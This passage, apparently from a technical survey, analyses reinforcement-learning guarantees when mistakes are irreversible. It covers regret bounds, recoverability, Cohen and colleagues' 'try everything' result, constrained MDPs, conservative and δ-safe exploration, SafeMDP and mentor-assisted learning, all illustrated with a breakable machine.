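### A machine that is hard to repair

Take the machine with the perfectly safe careful mode again, but let a repair attempt succeed with probability q. The rewards and the 10% risk of a fast step stay the same. If q is below 0.2, the careful policy is optimal, with a gain of 0.6. A repair takes 1/q steps on average, so a breakdown loses 0.6/q in reward, and a fast step has a Bellman gap of

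0.1 × 0.6/q − 0.3 = 0.06/q − 0.3.

The last column of the table shows how long the bound in Theorem 2 stays above T, with δ = 0.05.

| Chance that a repair succeeds | Diameter | Expected loss from one fast step | Steps until the bound is below T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.3 | 18 million |
| 0.01 | 100 | 5.7 | 2.3 billion |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 59.7 | 270 billion |
| one in a million | 1 million | 60,000 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
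| 0 | infinite | unlimited | never |

If a step takes an hour, the machine in the fourth row takes 114 years to repair on average. An operator who breaks it in the first week will probably never see it work again. In theory, however, the machine is communicating, so every mistake is repairable and UCRL2's regret eventually grows no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors. The operator could hardly tell it from a machine that is beyond repair, since 10,000 repair attempts in a row have only a 1% chance of including a success.

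A short trial also misses most of the damage. Expected regret can differ from the expected sum of Bellman gaps by as much as the bias span, which is 600,000 here. Suppose the operator goes fast once and then acts optimally for 10,000 steps. The fast step has a gap of 60,000, but only about 600 of that expected loss, or 1%, occurs within the trial.

At q = 0, "broken" is a trap. The optimal gain is 0.6 from a working machine and 0 from a broken one, so regret has to be measured against the optimal gain from the learner's starting state. A breakdown at step n adds about 0.6(T − n) to the regret, which grows linearly with T.

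### Why no learner can guarantee sublinear regret

Suppose the operator knows everything about the machine except q, which is either 0 or 0.3. If q is 0.3, always going fast is the better policy, with a gain of 0.675. As before, the operator can learn q only by breaking the machine. An operator who never breaks it loses 0.075 a step if q is 0.3, and one who breaks it loses 0.6 a step if q is 0.

Choosing at random does not solve the problem. Let β be the probability that the operator ever breaks the machine. This probability is the same for both machines, because they behave identically until the first breakdown. In the long run, the operator loses at least 0.075(1 − β) a step on the repairable machine and 0.6β on the other. The best compromise is β = 1/9, where the operator loses about 0.067 a step on either machine. Whatever the operator does, regret grows in proportion to T on at least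 one of them.

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter (2000) considered whether a single policy could match the best policy in every environment, apart from lower-order terms. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, presents a counterexample and credits it to Hutter. In one environment, taking action α first leads to a reward of 0 forever, and taking action β first leads to a reward of 1 forever. A second environment swaps the two actions. A learner that starts with α has a regret of T in the first environment and none in the second, and starting with β reverses this. Choosing by coin toss gives an expected regret of T/2 in both.

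Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which any untried action might lead to a very good outcome or to disaster. The learner therefore can neither ignore such an action nor risk trying it.

The argument holds only if both environments are possible. An operator who knows from the manual that the machine cannot be repaired can simply be careful. Plaut and colleagues sort the ways around the problem by whether they assume that every error is recoverable, that the learner has prior knowledge of the dangers, or that it can get outside help, for example from a mentor.

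### Recoverability

Leike's version of the recoverability assumption applies to environments far more general than MDPs, in which the next observation and reward may depend on the whole history. It uses discounted reward with a weight γ_t for step t. V* is the highest expected weighted reward from the present step onwards, divided by the sum of the remaining weights, so it always lies between 0 and 1. An environment is recoverable if

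sup over π of | E*[V* at step t] − E^π[V* at step t] | → 0 as t → ∞.

E* is the expectation for a learner that has followed the optimal policy from the start, and E^π is the expectation for one that has followed π. The condition therefore compares an optimal past with the worst possible past. V* assumes optimal behaviour from step t on in both cases, and the difference between the two expectations of V* has to vanish.

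Whether the value lost to a mistake vanishes over time depends on the discounting as well as on the environment. With a fixed discount factor, the learner looks about the same distance ahead at every step, so a repair takes up the same share of that horizon whenever it happens. For γ = 0.99 and q = 0.1, a broken machine is worth 0.055 less than a working one at every step, so even this easily repaired machine fails the condition.

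The condition holds for every weakly communicating environment with finitely many states if the horizon grows without limit. With γ_t = e^(−√t)/√t, for example, the horizon grows like √t. But recovery can still be very slow. When repairs succeed one time in a million, a broken machine is worth about a third less than a working one even after 10¹² steps. If repairs never succeed (q = 0), the condition fails under any discounting.

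*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that regret grows more slowly than T if the environment is recoverable, the learner's expected shortfall from the optimal value V* tends to zero, the discount weights are positive and decreasing, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than t. Regret here means the shortfall from the policy with the highest expected total reward over the same T steps.

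The proof combines two comparisons. The shortfall from V* measures the learner against the best policy from its present position, and recoverability ensures that this position is nearly as good as the one an optimal learner would have reached. Together they limit the shortfall from the best policy since the beginning. If the discounted shortfall stays below ε from step t₀ on, regret after T steps is at most

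t₀ + ε(T − t₀ + 1) + H(1 + ε)/(1 − ε),

where H is the number of steps after T that contain all but a share ε of the remaining weight. Divided by T, this tends to ε, and ε can be as small as one likes.

Leike and colleagues show that a form of posterior sampling meets the requirement on the learner, so its regret is sublinear in every recoverable environment in the class it considers. But the theorem gives no way to calculate t₀, so it doesn't give a numerical bound on regret for any finite T.

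Without recoverability, even a fully informed policy can have linear regret if it maximises discounted reward. On the machine with q = 0 and γ = 0.8, always going fast has a total discounted value of 3.21, compared with 3.00 for always being careful. Going fast is therefore the discounted optimum, but it wrecks the machine after ten steps on average and loses 0.6 a step from then on.

### Why asymptotically optimal learners try everything

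Asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement than sublinear regret, because the learner only has to do as well as possible eventually, from whatever state it has reached by then. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even this weaker requirement has drastic consequences in a dangerous environment.

An environment is computable if a computer program can calculate its probabilities to any precision. A learner is strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall from V* tends to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the running average of the shortfall tends to zero.

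The theorem is about events, such as "the machine breaks for good". An event is accessible infinitely often if some situation that a program can recognise keeps recurring, and a fixed plan of k steps, started in that situation, causes the event with at least some fixed probability ε > 0. Otherwise, the event becomes inaccessible. For the machine with q = 0, the situation is that the machine is working, and the plan is a single fast step, which breaks it for good with probability 0.1.

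Cohen and colleagues also assume that the true environment has no heaven, meaning that no course of action has a value that approaches 1. Such a value would mean near-maximal reward forever. Individual rewards of 1 may still occur infinitely often. The machine satisfies this assumption because a careful step earns only 0.6 and a fast one 0.9.

Under this assumption, if a learner is strongly asymptotically optimal, then any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1.

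To see why, suppose an operator went fast n times without a breakdown and then stayed careful forever. Now suppose a rival machine behaves identically until the next fast step, after which it gives a reward of 1 forever. The operator's records fit both machines equally well. On the rival, the operator could always obtain a value of 1 but gets only 0.6, so the shortfall never tends to zero. The rival is computable, so this contradicts the guarantee. A strongly asymptotically optimal operator must therefore keep taking fast steps for as long as the machine works. Each fast step breaks the machine with probability 0.1, so the chance that it survives 44 of them is below 1%.

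Cohen and colleagues prove this for plans of any length in their Try Everything Lemma. The proof for longer plans uses induction. If the learner carries out the first m − 1 steps of an m-step plan infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step away from a possible heaven, so it must also take the last step infinitely often.

A weakly asymptotically optimal learner may neglect situations that become ever rarer, so the theorem guarantees less for it. Either the event happens, or situations that offer a fixed chance of it stop recurring for a positive share of the time. A machine that is operated carefully stays in working order, and so can be wrecked, at every step. The weaker guarantee therefore still implies that the learner will wreck it.

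A learner with low regret on every repairable machine would also break this one, because it has to keep trying the fast action. Cohen and colleagues say it is well known that learners designed for ergodic MDPs fall into traps. Their own result goes further because it applies to asymptotic optimality, a criterion under which past mistakes don't count.

### Destruction, incapacity and the scope of the theorem

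The paper's title refers to the event "the agent gets destroyed". Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave the definition of destruction open. It could mean that all future rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect its observations. If destruction becomes inaccessible, they call the agent incapacitated. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its capacity before it could no longer destroy itself, and they note that mental hospitals regard even pens as a means of self-destruction.

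This label goes beyond what the theorem proves. If an engineer disabled the fast mode, breakdowns would become inaccessible, but the operator would keep earning 0.6 a step and would hardly be incapacitated. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that, under a narrow definition, destruction could become inaccessible for reasons unrelated to true incapacitation.

The danger must also not fade over time. Suppose the engineer halved the risk of a breakdown after every fast step, starting from 0.1. The operator could then go fast infinitely often and still have an 81% chance of never breaking the machine. This is consistent with the theorem because the risk eventually falls below any fixed ε, so breakdowns count as inaccessible even though each fast step still carries some risk.

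Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires the agent to be asymptotically optimal, so their claim that their results apply to any agent that cannot exclude a computable environment in advance is too broad. AIXI, Hutter's idealised Bayesian agent, considers every computable environment and maximises expected discounted reward under its beliefs, but it is not asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter credit Orseau with proving this. The key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

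Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler Bayesian agent that chooses between two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second either gives 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second action giving 0 forever and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each i, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it gives 0 forever rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries it again. If the second action starts to give 1 at step 1,000, the agent gets 1/2 less per step than it could from then on.

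A Bayesian agent can thus decline a risk, but only if its prior beliefs lead it to. If the machine's q is either 0 or 0.3, an operator who maximises expected long-run average reward will break the machine to test repairs only if they think the probability that q is 0.3 exceeds 0.6/0.675, or 8/9. An operator who starts out 95% sure that repairs work will therefore break the machine even if q is 0 and it can't be repaired. Leike and colleagues cite an earlier result that a particularly bad prior can make a Bayesian agent follow almost any bad policy, provided that the policy earns some reward.

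Strictly, the theorem also doesn't apply to most algorithms in use. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. The known examples of asymptotically optimal agents are mostly idealised Bayesian constructions, such as Inq, a randomised agent that Cohen and colleagues cite as strongly asymptotically optimal under geometric discounting. The theorem doesn't cover UCRL2, but UCRL2 would still break the machine because it is designed to assume the best about a fast mode it has hardly tried.

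### Measures that forgive a wrecked machine

In a trap, every policy is equally bad, so asymptotic optimality counts a trapped learner as optimal. Leike and colleagues conclude that this criterion gives a learner no incentive to avoid traps. An asymptotically optimal learner must even explore them, because they might contain large rewards.

γ-regret, which Liu and Su introduced in 2021, is the discounted regret from the analysis of FOCUS. It too judges the learner from its own current state:

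γ-regret after T steps = Σ [ (1 − γ) V(s_t) − r_t ],

where V is now the optimal discounted value without normalisation, and s_t is the learner's state at step t. Zamir and colleagues acknowledge that this may look weaker than ordinary regret, but see an advantage in it, since sublinear bounds on γ-regret need no assumption about which states lead to which.

The table gives expected values for two operators on the machine with q = 0, over a million steps and with γ = 0.99. One is always careful, and the other goes fast until the machine breaks.

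| Measure | Always careful | Fast until it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| total reward | 600,000 | 9 |
| regret against a gain of 0.6 | 0 | 599,991 |
| γ-regret | 0 | −3 |
| steps far from optimal, as a PAC bound counts them | 0 | 10 |
| shortfall from V* in the limit | 0 | 0 |

The operator who wrecks the machine has lower γ-regret than the careful one. Each of the ten fast steps earns 0.3 more than the benchmark of 0.6, and once the machine is broken, the benchmark and the reward both fall to zero. This operator would also satisfy PAC bounds, having made ten bad decisions and then none. Lattimore and Hutter remark that PAC algorithms for finite MDPs share the problem.

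The FOCUS analysis converts a bound on γ-regret to one on ordinary regret by adding a term of (1 − γ) · span(V) · T. This works in weakly communicating MDPs, but on the machine with q = 0 the span of V is 0.6/(1 − γ), so the added term equals 0.6T for any γ close to 1. A careful operator's total reward is also 0.6T, so the resulting bound gives no information.

Plaut and colleagues therefore group such measures with resets and communicating MDPs, as forms of the assumption that all errors are recoverable. The assumption restricts the environment in the other two cases, but with these measures it is part of the scoring, where a reader of the theorem can easily miss it.

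### When recovery is a fair assumption

Many systems can recover from mistakes. A simulator can restart, and a workshop can buy a new machine. If a replacement arrives after 100 steps on average, the model should use q = 0.01, however badly the old machine is damaged. A breakdown then loses 60 in reward, plus the price of the replacement, while careful operation earns 600,000 over a million steps. The ordinary regret theorems therefore bound the loss that matters to this workshop, although their constants remain large.

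Cohen and colleagues grant that their results in one sense justify assuming ergodicity, by which they mean the communicating property, because a learner's prospects without it are so bleak. They object to the assumption because of what can happen when it is wrong. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse with other noise, but one designed as if every mistake were reversible may fail catastrophically, because its design leaves out the possibility of catastrophe.

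Plaut and colleagues consider training an agent entirely in a laboratory where every error is recoverable. They object that a sufficiently general agent will still meet unfamiliar situations after deployment, that models often behave unpredictably in such situations, and that a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards. The objection is weaker for a narrow system whose working conditions closely match the laboratory.

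Whether a mistake is reversible also depends on what the designer includes in the state. The two-state model returns to "working" after a replacement even if the breakdown injured someone, because it has no state that records the injury. A theorem for communicating MDPs can then be correct about the model even though the harm is permanent.

Even for the machine itself, the severity of a breakdown depends on how the recovery time compares with the planned period of operation, not just on whether the diameter is finite. With q = 0.001, a breakdown is a minor setback in a run of a million steps but would probably end a run of 500. A careful operator cannot estimate q from its own records, so it must get the information from another source, such as the manufacturer's repair statistics or a replacement contract.

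## Limiting harm while learning

An operator who has the manufacturer's repair statistics still needs a way to use them to avoid breakdowns. Minimising regret does not do this directly, because a breakdown adds to regret only through the lost reward. If a breakdown can injure someone, the designer has to represent that harm separately, as a cost with its own limit, a shortfall from a policy already in use, or a set of states that the learner must not enter. All of these need knowledge that the learner in a standard regret theorem does not have. A human mentor can supply some of it during learning.

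### A separate limit on costs

In a constrained MDP, every action has a cost as well as a reward, and the long-run average cost has to stay at or below a threshold τ. Chen, Jain and Luo (2022), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints*, measure regret against the best policy that respects the limit. They also add up the violation,

violation after T steps = Σ [ c(s_t, a_t) − τ ].

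If each step the machine spends broken has a cost of 1, the average cost is the share of time it is broken. On the second machine from earlier, where a fast step causes a breakdown with probability 0.02, always going fast has a gain of 0.75 but leaves the machine broken a sixth of the time. With a cost limit of τ = 0.1, the best permitted policy goes fast on one working step in nine, chosen at random, and has a gain of 0.57. A cost limit can make randomising necessary, whereas some deterministic policy is always optimal without constraints.

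A cost limit also complicates optimism. UCRL2's proof limits the spread of computed values by assuming the planner can take the fastest route to a better state, but a constraint may forbid that route. Singh, Gupta and Shroff extended UCRL to ergodic constrained MDPs in 2020, but could only prove bounds of order T^(2/3) on both regret and constraint violation.

Chen and colleagues avoid optimistic planning over whole policies by extending MDP-OOMD, the policy-optimisation method described earlier. Their algorithm sets a penalty per unit of cost. In each episode it follows one policy and estimates the value of each action from the adjusted reward, r minus the penalty times c. It then raises the penalty if the measured average cost was above τ − ε, where ε is a small safety margin, and otherwise lowers it, though never below zero. On the second machine, the right penalty is 2.7 per broken step.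 Careful and fast operation then have the same adjusted gain, 0.3, so the operator is willing to mix them.

In ergodic MDPs, this algorithm has regret of order √T and a violation that does not grow with T, both up to logarithmic factors and with high probability. The violation stays constant because the algorithm aims for a margin ε below the limit, so later episodes incur less cost than allowed and eventually cancel the early excess. The margin lowers the best achievable gain by at most ε/(τ − c₀), where c₀ is the average cost of some policy that stays strictly below the limit. The algorithm requires c₀, the mixing time and the hitting time as inputs, but not the safe policy itself. It also takes all rewards and costs as given, so only the transitions are unknown.

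The constant is very large. For the original machine with τ = 0.2, the careful policy gives c₀ = 0.091. The proof shows that the total violation is at most zero once T is large enough for the required margin to fit comfortably between c₀ and τ. For shorter runs, it bounds the violation only by 1 per step. The changeover comes at about 4 × 10¹¹ steps if constants and logarithms are ignored, and at about 10⁵⁰ steps with the constants Chen and colleagues published.

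The theorem's parameter settings also allow a lot of early harm. In a run of a billion steps, the operator would choose between careful and fast operation by coin toss throughout the first episode, which lasts 2.8 million steps. The machine would break down about 100,000 times in that episode, compared with 26,000 under careful operation. The penalty for breakdowns starts at zero, and with these settings it could not rise above about 10⁻¹⁴ during the run. A practitioner would choose shorter episodes and larger updates, but the theorem would then no longer apply.

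### Later results for constrained MDPs

*Regret Guarantees for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Long-Term Average Constraints* (Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal, 2021) uses posterior sampling. In each episode, its algorithm follows the best policy that meets the limit in the sampled model. If no policy meets the limit, the algorithm ignores it until the next episode.

Chen and colleagues found a mistake in an earlier version of the proof, which assumed that no policy's bias span exceeds the diameter. This is false for a machine with two repair methods, one that succeeds 10% of the time and one that succeeds 1% of the time. The diameter is 10, but the policy of a careful operator who always picks the worse method has a bias span of 30. The later version's bound replaces the diameter with the longest expected travel time between two states under any policy.

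In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*, Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024) present algorithms with regret of order √T and zero constraint violation in ergodic MDPs. They assume that some policy stays below the limit by a margin that depends on T. For the original machine with τ = 0.2, the careful policy has enough margin only if T exceeds about 125 million steps, or about four years at one step per second.

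These algorithms store an estimate for every transition, which is impossible in very large environments. *Learning General Parameterized Policies for Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDPs* (Bai, Mondal and Aggarwal, 2024) therefore analyses a policy-gradient method for policies with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks. This method, too, penalises violations. If the penalty weight changes slowly, regret is lower but violations are higher, and the best balance makes both of order T^(4/5). For comparison, the paper cites Triple-QA, a tabular algorithm that needs no model of the transitions. All orders in the table omit logarithms.

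| Algorithm | Environments | Regret | Summed violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh, Gupta and Shroff | ergodic | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Chen and colleagues, policy optimisation | ergodic | √T | constant |
| Agarwal and colleagues | ergodic | √T | √T |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | ergodic | √T | 0 |
| Triple-QA | ergodic | T^(5/6) | 0 |
| Bai and colleagues | ergodic | T^(4/5) | T^(4/5) |
| Chen and colleagues, tractable planner | weakly communicating | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
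| Chen and colleagues, intractable planner | weakly communicating | √T | √T |

### What a limit on the sum allows

A learner can exceed the limit at some steps and still have a violation of zero in this table, because steps below the limit offset steps above it. Aggarwal and colleagues write that a learner without a good model violates the constraints at first.

On the original machine with τ = 0.2, a million careful steps stay below the limit by a total of 109,000. The operator could then go fast at every opportunity for 364,000 steps, with the machine broken half the time, before the summed violation rose to zero. Those steps would include about 18,000 breakdowns, compared with 3,300 in the same number of careful steps. The sum doesn't depend on the order of the steps, so the operator could also run the fast steps first and the careful ones afterwards.

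Aggarwal and colleagues count a negative total as zero, which does not prevent the offsetting. A stricter measure would count only the excess of each policy the learner uses,

Σ max{ 0, average cost of the policy at step t − τ },

and in the example it would be 109,000 instead of zero. An order-√T bound on this sum would rule out long periods of violation, but it would still allow short ones.

Ruling out violations altogether takes stronger assumptions. Chen and colleagues cite a method by Zheng and Ratliff with no constraint violation and regret of order T^(3/4). The method requires known transition probabilities and a starting policy that already meets the constraints.

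### Keeping up with a known policy

A workshop that already has an acceptable policy for running its machine may not want to specify costs. It can instead use conservative exploration, which requires the learner's total reward after every step t to be at least (1 − α) times what the existing policy would have earned by then. Chen and colleagues list several studies of this idea in bandits, including a 2020 study by Garcelon and co-authors.

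The learner follows the known policy until it has saved up enough reward to explore. If the known policy is careful operation of the original machine and α is 0.1, each careful step saves 0.0545 on average. A breakdown loses 5.45, so every 100 careful steps save enough to cover one extra breakdown.

This requirement applies at every step, not just to the final sum, so the learner cannot take a large loss early and make it up later. But it still lets the learner offset bad steps with earlier good ones. After 10,000 careful steps, the operator could go fast at every opportunity for the next 13,000 steps without falling below 90% of the careful policy's expected reward. The machine would break down about 670 times in that period instead of 120.

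The requirement is also harder to enforce in an MDP than in a bandit. A bandit learner can check beforehand whether it has accumulated enough reward above the requirement to absorb the worst outcome of a single step, but a learner in an MDP must also allow for the time it takes to return to states where the known policy performs as usual. If the machine has a perfectly safe careful mode but cannot be repaired, an operator who wrecks it after 10,000 careful steps still meets the 90% requirement for about another 1,100 steps, and then breaches it permanently. To prevent this, the operator would need to know something about repairs before the first fast step.

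### Staying able to return

A more direct way to avoid traps is to explore only where a way back exists. Moldovan and Abbeel start from a belief, which assigns probabilities to possible transition laws, and suppose that someone recalls the learner at a random time. An exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy would then bring the learner back to its home state with probability at least δ.

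The return policy has to be the same for every transition law in the belief, because the learner won't know which law is true when it is recalled. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which one of two routes leads home, and the learner considers each equally likely. A definition that only required some route to exist would count the trip as safe.

Checking that recovery is possible in the average of the possible models can also miss the risk of permanent failure. Suppose the operator is 90% sure that each repair succeeds with probability 0.3 and thinks that otherwise repairs never succeed. In the average model, a repair succeeds with probability 0.27, so the machine is certain to work again eventually. But the operator actually believes there is a 10% chance that a broken machine will never work again.

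Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so they replace the true chance of return with a lower bound that is easier to compute. The bound uses the average model but subtracts a penalty for every uncertain transition. For the operator, each repair attempt has a penalty of 0.054 and repair takes 3.7 attempts under the average model, so the bound is 0.8, while the true chance of return is 0.9. The estimated risk of not returning is therefore twice the true risk, and Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor of two in their grid-world experiments.

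The experiment tested the method on a model of a 2 km by 1 km area of Martian terrain, divided into 20-metre squares. The simulated rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only up to 5 degrees, so a crater could trap it. Each run lasted 15,000 steps. The table shows how much uncertainty about the terrain the rover removed, measured as a reduction in entropy.

| Safety level δ | Uncertainty removed | Planning time per step |
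|---|---|---|
| none | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

Caution does not always slow learning, at least where a single mistake ends it. The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the strictest rover learned more than twice as much. A rover that checked the average model at a safety level of 0.98 did as badly as the unrestricted one.

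The safety level applies to each plan separately, and the algorithm makes a new plan at every step, with the current state as its home. For the operator with the uncertain repairs, a plan with six fast steps followed by careful operation is 0.95-safe. If the machine survives, the operator has learned nothing new about repairs, so the next plan may again contain six fast steps. An operator who keeps taking fast steps will eventually break the machine, and the risk of losing it for good is then 10%, even though every plan kept that risk below 5%.

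The basic definition also doesn't limit how long the return can take. If a repair succeeds once in a million attempts, return is certain in the long run, so every policy counts as safe at any level. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter version that requires a return within a fixed number of steps, which would exclude that case.

### Certifying states before visiting them

A learner can avoid dangerous states without first visiting one only if it can infer something about unvisited states from those it has visited. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) assume that every state has an unknown safety value and that the learner must visit only states whose value is above a threshold. The values of two states differ by at most a known constant L times the distance between them, so nearby states have similar values.

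Suppose the machine has a speed dial from 0 to 1 and breaks if the strain exceeds 1. The operator knows that strain changes by at most 2 per unit on the dial. At a setting of 0.5, a gauge accurate to within 0.1 shows a strain of 0.7, so the true strain is at most 0.8. Moving the dial to 0.6 adds at most 0.2, which keeps the strain from exceeding 1, so every setting up to 0.6 is safe to try. If the gauge then shows 0.75 at 0.6, the safe range extends to 0.675.

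The algorithm, SafeMDP, fits a Gaussian process to its measurements. This is a probability distribution over functions, and it gives an estimate and a margin of error for the safety value of every state. SafeMDP enters a state only if it meets three conditions:

- The lower confidence limit of some known safe state, minus L times the distance, is still above the threshold.
- The learner can reach the state in one step from the safe region.
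- A path through safe states leads back from it.

SafeMDP narrows the states it may enter to those where a good measurement would certify new states as safe. It then travels to the one with the most uncertain value, takes a measurement and recalculates the safe region.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeMDP never visits an unsafe state and finds the whole safely reachable region, to within a chosen accuracy, after a finite number of measurements. This guarantee covers every state visited during the run, so safe steps cannot offset an unsafe one. However, the algorithm requires deterministic transitions that are known in advance and a starting set of states known to be safe. It is designed to map the safe region rather than collect reward along the way, and it cannot discover safe states that lie beyond an unsafe gap.

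The SafeMDP experiment used a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars divided into one-metre squares. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without an unsafe move. A version that didn't check whether it could return soon got stuck. One that ignored the slope limit entered the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move, as did random exploration. A version that didn't seek measurements that would extend the safe region stayed safe but explored only a small part of it.

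The theorem does not cover this experiment. For 525 measurements and δ = 0.05, its formula gives a margin of error of at least 480 standard deviations, but Turchetta and colleagues used 1.4 and tuned the model to the terrain. They say this aims for safety at each iteration instead of over the whole run. The experiment is evidence that a much smaller margin can work where the terrain is smooth enough. A machine that suddenly resonates at one speed would break the smoothness assumption, and the operator might find out only when the machine failed.

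### Leaving exploration to a mentor

A learner that knows nothing about unvisited states can get help from someone who knows something about them. After their result on the dangers of asymptotic optimality, Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor.

Mentee is Bayesian, so it keeps a probability for each possible environment. It estimates how much its beliefs would change if the mentor took over, comparing periods of different lengths. It measures this change by the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between its beliefs after and before each period. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor.

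For example, suppose Mentee assigns equal probability to two possible risks that a fast step breaks the machine, 0.1 and 0.02. The expected information gain from watching the mentor take one fast step is 0.015. Once Mentee assigns 99% probability to the higher risk, the expected gain from watching another is 30 times smaller. Mentee therefore defers to the mentor less often as it becomes more certain.

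Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of Mentee deferring to the mentor tends to zero and that, in the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor. In a simple environment with a trap and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

The mentor's habits limit what Mentee can learn. Mentee can't learn about fast steps by watching a mentor who never goes fast, however long it watches. The guarantee also holds only in the limit, so it doesn't bound the number of mistakes along the way. Plaut and colleagues add that earlier work on mentors doesn't always guarantee reward, and that the guarantees it does give mostly measure the agent's performance from whatever state its own mistakes have left it in.

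### A regret bound with irreversible mistakes

Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then acts independently. If the agent wrecks the machine, the mentor's machine keeps working, and the resulting difference in reward counts as regret. The mentor does not have to be optimal. At each step, the agent may ask what the mentor would do in the current state and gets the answer before acting.

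The theorem covers environments with traps, no resets and infinitely many states. Under standard online learning assumptions and one further assumption about similar states, there is an algorithm whose regret and number of questions both grow more slowly than T, so the average shortfall from the mentor and the share of steps on which the agent asks both tend to zero. This is possible despite the impossibility results for learners without help, because the agent can learn from the mentor that an action is dangerous without trying it.

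The algorithm mostly follows an ordinary online learning method that works well when no catastrophe is possible, and it asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues treat avoiding catastrophe as a separate goal and first prove that the algorithm achieves it. They then show that any algorithm with such a general guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

The irreparable machine makes this link plausible, because regret measures the harm in that setting. Suppose an agent copies a careful mentor but has a probability p of wrecking the machine at some point in T steps. Its expected regret is at most 0.6pT, which grows more slowly than T if p tends to zero as T grows. The reverse is also roughly true. A wreck in the first half of the run loses at least 0.3T, so a bound on regret limits the probability of such a wreck to about the bound divided by 0.3T.

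But the limit on that probability can be weak. If regret were T^(3/4), the chance of a wreck in the first half of a million-step run could still be about 10%. Regret is also measured against the mentor, so an agent that copies a reckless mentor has no regret even though it wrecks the machine just as often.

### Why similar states must have similar answers

The further assumption, called local generalization, is that the agent can transfer what it learns from one state to similar states, though less reliably the more the states differ. In a simple version, if the mentor recommends an action in one state, taking that action in a state at distance d loses at most a constant times d. The agent therefore needs a way to measure distances between states.

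Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable with infinitely many states. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in the real world will probably never see exactly the same state twice. If the right action could change arbitrarily between nearly identical states, the agent could learn nothing about its present state from earlier answers, and would have to ask for help at every step or risk a wrong action.

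Even when the operator uses similarity between states, learning can take many questions if states have many dimensions. Suppose the state consists of gauge readings between 0 and 1, and the operator asks a question unless an earlier one was about a state within 0.05 of the current state on every gauge. The operator then asks at most 20 questions with one gauge, 8,000 with three, and 64 million with six.

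The regret bound also worsens as the number of dimensions, n, increases. Over T steps, it grows in proportion to T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Halving the bound on average regret per step takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension, and about 4 million times as many with ten.

If there are finitely many states, an agent could eventually ask its mentor about every one. According to Plaut and colleagues, two 2019 papers, one by Maillard and co-authors and one by Kosoy, obtained regret bounds for this case that grow in proportion to the number of states. Kosoy's agent can outperform its mentor, approaching the optimal reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. But the agent has to keep a probability for each possible environment, and the analysis assumes that there are finitely many environments.

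Distances between states can also mislead. Of two machines with the same gauge readings, one may have a crack that no gauge detects. The agent would treat them as the same state and have no reason to ask before running the cracked machine fast.

### What the methods need to know and how much they slow learning

| Method | Knowledge needed in advance | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, ergodic case | all costs, mixing and hitting times, the average cost of some safe policy | summed violation |
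| Conservative exploration | an acceptable policy and the reward it earns | shortfall in total reward |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | reliable beliefs about the transitions | chance of being unable to return, for each plan |
| SafeMDP | the transitions, a safe starting set, the smoothness of the safety value | unsafe states visited in the whole run |
| Mentee | a mentor, beliefs that include the true environment | long-run shortfall from the mentor |
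| Plaut and colleagues | a mentor, a distance between states, a set of candidate policies | total shortfall from the mentor, number of questions |

The constrained algorithms need the least information about particular dangers, but they allow the most harm at the start. SafeMDP allows almost none, but someone has to describe most of the environment beforehand. An error in that description is dangerous because the learner relies on the description where it has no data. For example, if the smoothness constant is too small, SafeMDP will certify unsafe states as safe.

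How much safety limits slow learning depends on how cautious the designer is. In conservative exploration, about 263 fast steps are enough to make a close rival of the original machine ten times less plausible. The safety limit permits their expected loss after about 920 steps when α = 0.1, and after about 92,000 when α = 0.001. An agent using SafeMDP may have to travel a long way through known territory between two measurements. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover took three to seven times as long to plan each step as the unrestricted one.

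Asking a mentor who knows the answer can be far easier than any of this. A single question to the manufacturer may settle whether a broken machine can be repaired. But if nobody has tried to repair that model, the manufacturer is guessing too.

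## From a regret bound to a deployed policy

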